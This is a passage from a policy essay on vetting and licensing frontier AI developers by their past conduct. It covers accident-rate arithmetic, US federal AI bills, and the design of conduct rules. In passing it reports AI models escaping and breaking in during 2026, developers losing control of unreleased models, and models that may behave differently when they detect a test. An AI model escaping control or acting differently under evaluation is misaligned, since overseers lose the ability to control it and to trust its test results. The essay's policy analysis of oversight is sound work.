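A licence usually lasts longer than a year, and the flag looks more useful over a longer period. If the risks stay constant and are twice as high for flagged companies, a flagged company has about a 29% chance of at least one accident in ten years, compared with 15% for an unflagged one. A regulator might well worry about a 29% chance, but if it refused every flagged company, about seven in ten of those it refused would not have had an accident in that time.

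### What a weak warning can justify

The same flag is much more useful for deciding which companies to audit. Suppose an extra audit cuts a company's accident risk that year by a tenth. Auditing all 200 flagged company-years would then prevent about 0.67 accidents, twice as many as the 0.33 or so prevented by auditing 200 of the others. A mistaken audit also does far less harm than a mistaken refusal.

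A regulator can also rely less on what a flagged company reports about itself. If a developer has hidden an incident before, inspectors can ask for the raw logs of its safety tests instead of a summary, and give its staff a confidential way to report hazards directly to the government. Both measures place little burden on an honest company and provide new evidence about hazards, which an old offence cannot.

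Very severe harm can justify refusing a licence, but a conduct test changes that decision only within a limited range of harm. If a developer's work is worth $1 billion a year to the public, and refusing a licence loses all of it, refusal makes sense when the yearly risk of an accident multiplied by the harm exceeds $1 billion. The harm would therefore have to exceed about $30 billion for a flagged company with a 3.3% risk, and about $60 billion for an unflagged company with a 1.7% risk.

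A flag that doubles the risk affects the decision only if the harm is between $30 billion and $60 billion. The regulator should license both companies if the harm is below that range and refuse both if it is above. A flag that raises the risk fivefold widens the range to between $18 billion and $90 billion. If an AI accident could kill millions of people, that is a reason for strict controls on every developer, including those with spotless records.

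These figures are invented, and nobody knows the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. Refusing one developer may also achieve less than calculated, because its customers and engineers could move to a rival. But the possibility of severe harm does strengthen the case for brief, reversible measures, such as pausing a release for a week while inspectors check a suspicious test result.

### How long it would take to test the link

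AI researchers cannot simply wait for better evidence. Suppose 10% of developers with clean records have a serious incident each year, compared with 20% of those with bad records. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need this many developer-years in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)²

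The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% threshold and the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 200 developer-years per group, so a study with five developers in each group would take 40 years. With only the five best-known American developers, split into groups of two and three, it would take roughly 80 years.

Differences are even harder to detect when accidents are rarer. Detecting a rise in the annual accident rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 developer-years in each group, or 460 years with five developers in each. But detecting a rise from 10% to 50% would take fewer than 20 developer-years per group, or about four years with five developers in each.

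The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but the 2026 break-ins at Anthropic and Meta involved the same contractor. Researchers could make faster progress by studying near misses, which happen more often than disasters, but developers would need to report them consistently.

### What the laws and bills would do

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Neither requires a regulator to judge a developer's character before it trains or releases a model. Past violations raise the maximum penalty in New York, from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity.

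Congress has passed no comparable law, but its members have put forward several proposals. The earliest version of one of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. The heavier duties depend on size:

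- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the government. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

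To register, a large developer would have to disclose the names it does business under and its main owners. A privately held one would also have to list anyone who had owned 5% or more in the past five years. Coal regulators use similar disclosures to trace past violations. Registration under the July text would not test a developer's fitness, however, because the text does not require developers to report violations and does not let officials reject a registration because of what they find.

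A developer's record matters in only a few places in the text. The government could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, or to check whether the developer had made the corrections its verifier recommended. The maximum penalty for most breaches would be $1 million a day, with no increase for repeat offenders.

The July text is stricter about the verifiers' own records. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be careful. But developers would choose which verifier to hire, so a developer with something to hide could look for the most lenient one.

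The bill has since changed, and there are now two rival proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared all three on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the first bill's July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

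| Proposal | Control over release | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Emergency orders can halt a model | Licensed private verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model needs approval | Independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government evaluators inside the companies |

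Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to licensing, but the licence would apply to the model rather than the developer. Two weeks earlier, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors had released an outline that included incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

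In their comparison of the three proposals, Hashim and colleagues mention no rule that would make approval depend on a developer's past conduct. The comparison is short, so they could have left out a clause on repeat offenders, but they are unlikely to have missed a full fitness test like the one for airlines.

Some have also used the industry's past conduct to justify rules for every developer. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had broken the public's trust "time and again" and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI (2026)). They asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, drew a similar lesson from Congress's failure to regulate social media. Justifying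 rules for every developer takes much weaker evidence than ranking the developers, because it does not require knowing which company is the most dangerous.

### Should the government license developers?

The argument for licensing is that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and no fine can undo an epidemic. A licence lets the government ask for proof of safety first, and restrict the licence if the developer breaks its conditions. The summer's escapes strengthen this argument because they happened before the public had the models, so a law that applied only when a company released a product would not have covered them.

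Licensing a company could also cover things that no test of a finished model can reveal, such as how well the company protects the model from theft and whether anyone monitors tests overnight.

However, a licensing authority could easily slow useful work without making anyone safer. It would have no tested way to forecast which developers will have accidents, as the sample-size calculation shows. Refusing a license would also do unusual harm in an industry with so few leading companies. Closing one of five would leave the other four with less competition, and perhaps less reason to compete on safety.

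Established companies may also gain from a licence that newcomers struggle to get. OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. That support could have been sincere and also have served OpenAI's interests, since the company was already ahead.

OpenAI has since proposed a milder plan, published in June, under which the government would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Lawmakers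 should listen to AI companies because they know the most about how their models work, but the companies that would be vetted also have an interest in an easy test.

### Judging the model or the company

Testing a developer's models avoids most of the problems with judging the developer by its past conduct. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not its developer treats its workers well and pays its taxes. A new company's models can be given the same tests as an established company's. Officials also have less room to favor their friends, because other experts can repeat a technical test and check the result.

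The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER text follow this approach. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer's bad reputation would not be enough. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and bind any company that took over the developer, so the developer could not avoid it by changing names.

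But a model test depends on the developer in ways that a crash test does not. Inspectors can buy a car from a dealer, while an unreleased model exists only on computers that the developer controls. The developer could submit a version with stronger safeguards than the one it plans to sell, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in the laboratory than on the road. It could also change the model after the test. Some models might also behave differently when they detect a test, even if the developer is honest.

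Past conduct is therefore best used to decide how far to trust the evidence a developer supplies. If a developer has an honest record, inspectors might accept its word on which version of a model they are testing. A developer with a history of false reports should have to give inspectors direct access, so that they can compare the tested version with the released one. In both cases, the test result decides whether the model is safe enough. This approach also avoids punishing a company twice for an offence that has nothing to do with its models.

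Past conduct can also help with risks that testing misses. Suppose a developer's model passes every test, but the developer failed to report a theft of its last model. The tests don't measure the risk of another theft, but the developer's failure to report the first one is a good reason to inspect its security before it trains a more powerful model.

### The Fable 5 order and the danger of discretion

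In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Export controls let officials restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreigners on grounds of national security or foreign policy. They can do so without finding that a company has broken a safety rule or that its model is riskier than a rival's. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

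There are good reasons for a government to have a power like this. It may learn from a secret source that foreign spies are trying to copy a model, and it could not explain that in a public hearing without exposing the source. It may also have only hours to act, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

When the government acts quickly and in secret, it is also hard to distinguish a safety decision from a political one. If officials restrict one company's model but not a similar one from another company, outsiders cannot tell whether they saw a technical difference or preferred the other company. Even a justified order can then discourage developers from criticising the government. A single order against one company is too little evidence of how officials would use the power in general, but a licensing law has to work even under officials its drafters would not trust.

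A broad test of character would make the problem worse. An official who disliked Anthropic could point to its settlement over pirated books, its abandoned promise to pause development, and the break-ins by its models. An official who liked Anthropic could reply that the books had nothing to do with safety, that rivals had weakened their promises too, and that a contractor had caused the break-ins. All of these statements would be true. Officials could argue the same way for or against any of the other four companies.

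The government can also shape the record it later judges. If the court had granted the Justice Department's request to dismiss the lawsuit over xAI's Mississippi turbines, xAI's legal record would have looked cleaner without any change to the turbines.

The July FRONTIER text includes a safeguard against this kind of discretion. It would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken on that ground. But the government might get around the safeguard by giving a different reason for an export order, such as keeping technology away from a foreign rival.

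The text also leaves the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, who would have to consult the department's head of AI security but could overrule them. Officials would have to put their reasons in writing and send each order to Congress within three days. Those duties would make a political decision easier to detect, though they would not prevent one.

The present arrangements are less settled. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval system in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Informal oversight can start much sooner than a law that takes 18 months. But without published criteria, developers cannot know what will satisfy the government, and the public cannot check whether they all face the same demands.

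### Designing a conduct rule

A rule for vetting AI developers should start with a short list of conduct that affects either the hazard or the evidence about it. The list should include deceiving a safety authority, hiding incidents, manipulating tests, blocking an assessor, and punishing staff who report dangers. It should leave out copyright, tax and competition offences. Lawmakers who want to punish those offences more heavily can raise the fines.

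This list would treat developers' known records differently from a ranking by penalties. Anthropic's book settlement would not count, nor would its decision to publicly weaken a voluntary promise. OpenAI's old exit agreements would count a little, and the natural response would be a confidential reporting channel. xAI's turbines would probably not count, since local officials knew about them.

The July FRONTIER text would make violations of some conduct that now only breaks a promise. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model's risks no later than the model's release. In 2025, Google and xAI each released a model weeks before its report. If either did so again, a regulator could consider a clear, dated breach instead of having to interpret a voluntary pledge.

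The rule should also cover failure to look for problems. The July text would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident, counted from when it learned enough to reasonably believe one had happened. A developer that fails to notice incidents, as OpenAI failed to notice its models' second escape, could therefore meet every deadline. Auditors should check whether a developer could have noticed an incident sooner.

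A regulator should require more proof for more severe actions. A credible complaint from an employee is enough to justify asking questions or examining logs. Before requiring more audits for a year, the regulator should give the developer a chance to reply and then find in writing that the misconduct probably happened. It should refuse or withdraw a licence only if there is clear proof of serious deception and evidence that the developer's present safeguards are inadequate.

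When a developer has settled a case, the regulator should look at the evidence behind the settlement and decide for itself whether the conduct was relevant. Companies often settle without admitting anything, because a trial would cost more. If regulators treated every settlement as guilt, developers would fight cases that they now resolve quickly, and victims would wait longer for payment. But ignoring settlements would let a rich developer buy a clean record.

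A conduct flag should lapse unless the regulator can renew it. Under the July text, a final emergency order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could extend it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. A conduct flag could last longer, perhaps two years, because it would impose less on the developer. No research on AI developers supports that exact figure, but their models and managers change quickly enough that ten years would be hard to defend.

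Renewal of the flag should depend on whether the people responsible are still in charge. If the developer has replaced them and an outside auditor has confirmed that its reports are now accurate, the flag should end early. This would give the developer a reason to make these changes.

**Appeal.** The July text would let a developer request a hearing on a provisional emergency order, see the information behind it and get a decision within 30 days. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the order until the Secretary issued a final one. A mistaken provisional order could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days before the order lapsed.

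That may be acceptable in an emergency. It makes less sense for a decision based on past conduct, which is rarely urgent. Extra audits could begin during an appeal, because they do little damage if the developer wins. A refusal based on past conduct should wait until an independent judge has reviewed it, but the emergency power should remain available if the model itself proves dangerous.

**New entrants.** A new developer has no record, which a regulator could mistake for a clean record or a suspicious one. Lighter checks for companies with long clean records would give them an advantage no newcomer could match. But if only bad records brought heavier checks, people with bad records would have a reason to start a new company. Regulators should therefore ask who owns and runs a new developer and whether those people were responsible for relevant misconduct elsewhere. Having merely worked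 for a company with a bad record should not count against someone, or engineers would be punished for their managers' decisions.

Size thresholds can protect small companies, but they can also leave a gap for well-funded developers with little revenue. The sponsors of the July bill presented its spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Yet a developer meets the thresholds only if it has both high spending and high revenue. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion and trained an extremely capable model, but had not begun to sell anything, would escape the annual audits and the duty to publish a safety framework. A June draft had a wider gap, because it did not count a company as a frontier developer at all unless its revenue exceeded $50 million. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws use revenue only to decide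 which developers are large.

A better threshold would depend on what the model can do or how much computing power went into it, rather than on what the company earns. Every developer that crossed it could start under the same conditions, such as frequent audits and direct access for inspectors, much as new airlines start with a limited number of aircraft. The regulator could relax these conditions as the developer's reports proved accurate. A newcomer could earn looser conditions in a year or two, and an established company that had lied to inspectors would have to earn them again.
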